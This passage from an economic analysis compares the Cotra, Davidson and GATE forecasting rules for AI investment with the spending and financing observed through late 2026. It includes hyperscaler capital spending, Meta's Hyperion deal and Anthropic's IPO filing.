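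The other measure is revenue. Davidson valued the automation of 6% of tasks at about $3 trillion a year. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A year later it took in $17 billion in a quarter, an annual rate of $68 billion, or about 2% of the $3 trillion. Revenue lags behind what AI can do, so AI may well have been able to automate more than 6% of tasks by late 2026, but that would not explain an acceleration in spending that began two or three years earlier.

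The simplest explanation is that companies invested because of what they expected AI to do. Davidson's trigger doesn't include expectations, though he set its threshold low to allow for them. Lowering the threshold further, to 1% or less, would move wake-up to about the right date. But the growth rates would still be wrong, because wake-up in his rule speeds up growth in the largest training run's share of computing far more than growth in world spending, and what happened was closer to the reverse.

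### Observed investment as a share of GWP

*GATE* is the easiest of the three to test, because its planner chooses a share of output for a specific year.

| | Share of GWP |
|---|---|
| GATE's planner in 2025, default | 24% |
| GATE's planner in 2025, with a research wedge and doubts about full automation | about 15% |
| Hyperscaler capital spending in 2025, all uses | 0.4% |
| World AI investment in 2026, Goldman Sachs | 0.9% |
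| Goldman Sachs' forecast for 2027 | 1.3% |
| Goldman Sachs' forecast for 2028 | 1.4% |

The planner's more cautious choice for 2025 is about 40 times what the hyperscalers spent that year and 17 times what the world is investing in 2026. Better measurement could not close this gap, because estimates of AI investment in the United States differ only by a factor of two or three. Juniewicz finds 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, Goldman Sachs expects 1.8% for the whole year, and Wachter and Wachter get 2.4% by dividing the five firms' worldwide spending by US output. The highest of these estimates is far below the planner's choice, as are the peaks of earlier build-outs of general-purpose technologies, which Goldman Sachs puts at 2% to 5% of GDP.

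The timing also differs, because real investment has climbed in steps from a small base. If it kept growing by 70% a year, roughly the recent growth rate of hyperscaler spending, it would reach 15% of GWP around 2032, about seven years later than in GATE. However, sustaining that growth would require a different economy from today's.

GATE gets one qualitative feature right, that investors spend heavily before AI earns much. But Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* notes that overbuilding or rivalry could also explain the early spending.

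GATE's planner also pays more for chips when it buys in a hurry, and so do real companies. Microsoft cut its plans for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Anthropic pays significantly more for computing under short-term commitments than under its multi-year deals. But GATE's premium is far too steep. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. At GATE's price of $30,000 per chip, the additional 13 million or so would cost $400 billion, which is near what the hyperscalers spent. GATE's default formula would multiply that price by 39 if the year's purchases are measured against the stock at the start of the year, or by about 18 if the stock grows smoothly during the year. Either way, the expansion would cost at least $7 trillion in the model. A lower premium would let the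 planner buy the same chips for less money, but it would also make larger purchases worthwhile, so it's unclear whether correcting it would raise or lower the planner's spending.

### How companies raised the money

Cash from operations paid for most of the build-out until 2026, but that source is nearly used up. Free cash flow is what a company has left from its operations after capital spending. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Their combined operations still covered their capital spending over that year, but in the third quarter alone, only Microsoft's free cash flow was positive. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus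 $42.4 billion.

Companies don't publish which money paid for which data centre, so nobody can give exact shares for the other sources. Individual deals show how those sources work.

The financing for Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana combines bonds with private credit, meaning money from investment funds instead of banks. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own most of the project, a joint venture that raised about $27 billion by selling bonds. Meta will rent the site from 2029, at first for four years, and has promised to compensate the bondholders for losses if it leaves before twenty years are up. 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026), a Chinese report on a Wall Street Journal analysis, explains that neither the rent nor the guarantee is on Meta's balance sheet yet. The joint venture, not Meta, owes the debt, so a count of Meta's own borrowing would leave it out.

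Oracle was the first large technology company whose free cash flow turned negative because of AI data centres, and it expects it to be positive again by 2028. In February 2026 it announced a $50 billion financing programme (Wachter and Wachter). It also plans to have suppliers finance equipment and customers pay in advance, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report in Chinese. Some customers supply their own chips, which are not included in Oracle's capital spending.

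Selling new shares matters most to the AI developers, which have no older business to fund them. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors and Anthropic raised $65 billion. Anthropic has since filed to go public, and its filing is the clearest evidence so far of how a leading developer funds its spending.

Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching $17 billion, while its operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. It went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company mainly blames expensive short-term computing. It also booked $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Without those charges and pay in shares, its profit was 15% of revenue, down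 from 19%. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that reflects the rising value of its convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, rather than money Anthropic spent.

The filing shows that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion in future, mostly on computing and infrastructure. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this falls due within twelve months. That is about a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace, and Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so the next year looks manageable. The whole sum equals thirteen years of revenue at the same pace, so Anthropic can meet it only if revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep paying. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing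 payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Contracts of this kind are now several times yearly investment. The five large technology firms have promised more than $3 trillion for future leases and purchases, and Alphabet's commitments are nearly eight times what they were a year earlier. Adding these sums to Anthropic's could count some spending twice, because Anthropic rents much of its computing from Amazon and Google. Its promise to pay rent and their promises to buy chips may cover the same data centre. If Anthropic's revenue fell short, its suppliers would still have to pay their own suppliers.

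### Which of these facts the rules could have registered

Cotra's rule depends only on the date, so it could not respond to any of them. Its forecasts have still come within a factor of about three of actual spending, closer than those of forecasters who had two more years of evidence. Asking what a confident developer would pay, as she did, seems to have been a better guide than recent budgets.

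Davidson's simulation could have responded to larger training runs and any extra economic growth from AI, but not to companies' belief in capabilities that AI did not yet have, which moved spending most. GATE's planner does base its spending on such beliefs, and it would also account for chips becoming scarce. But the model doesn't include commitments to other parties, so nothing in it corresponds to Anthropic's $895 billion or to Meta's guarantee to its bondholders.

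The three rules leave out lenders and shareholders, but so far that has not been their main source of error. All three went wrong when money was plentiful, so the record shows little about how they would do in a financial squeeze. A small test came in late October 2026, when Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day, wiping out $500 billion of market value, after it reported weak growth in its search business and heavy spending. The company kept its plans for 2026 and still expects to spend significantly more in 2027. It had already signed over a trillion dollars of contracts, which would have made it hard to cut back.
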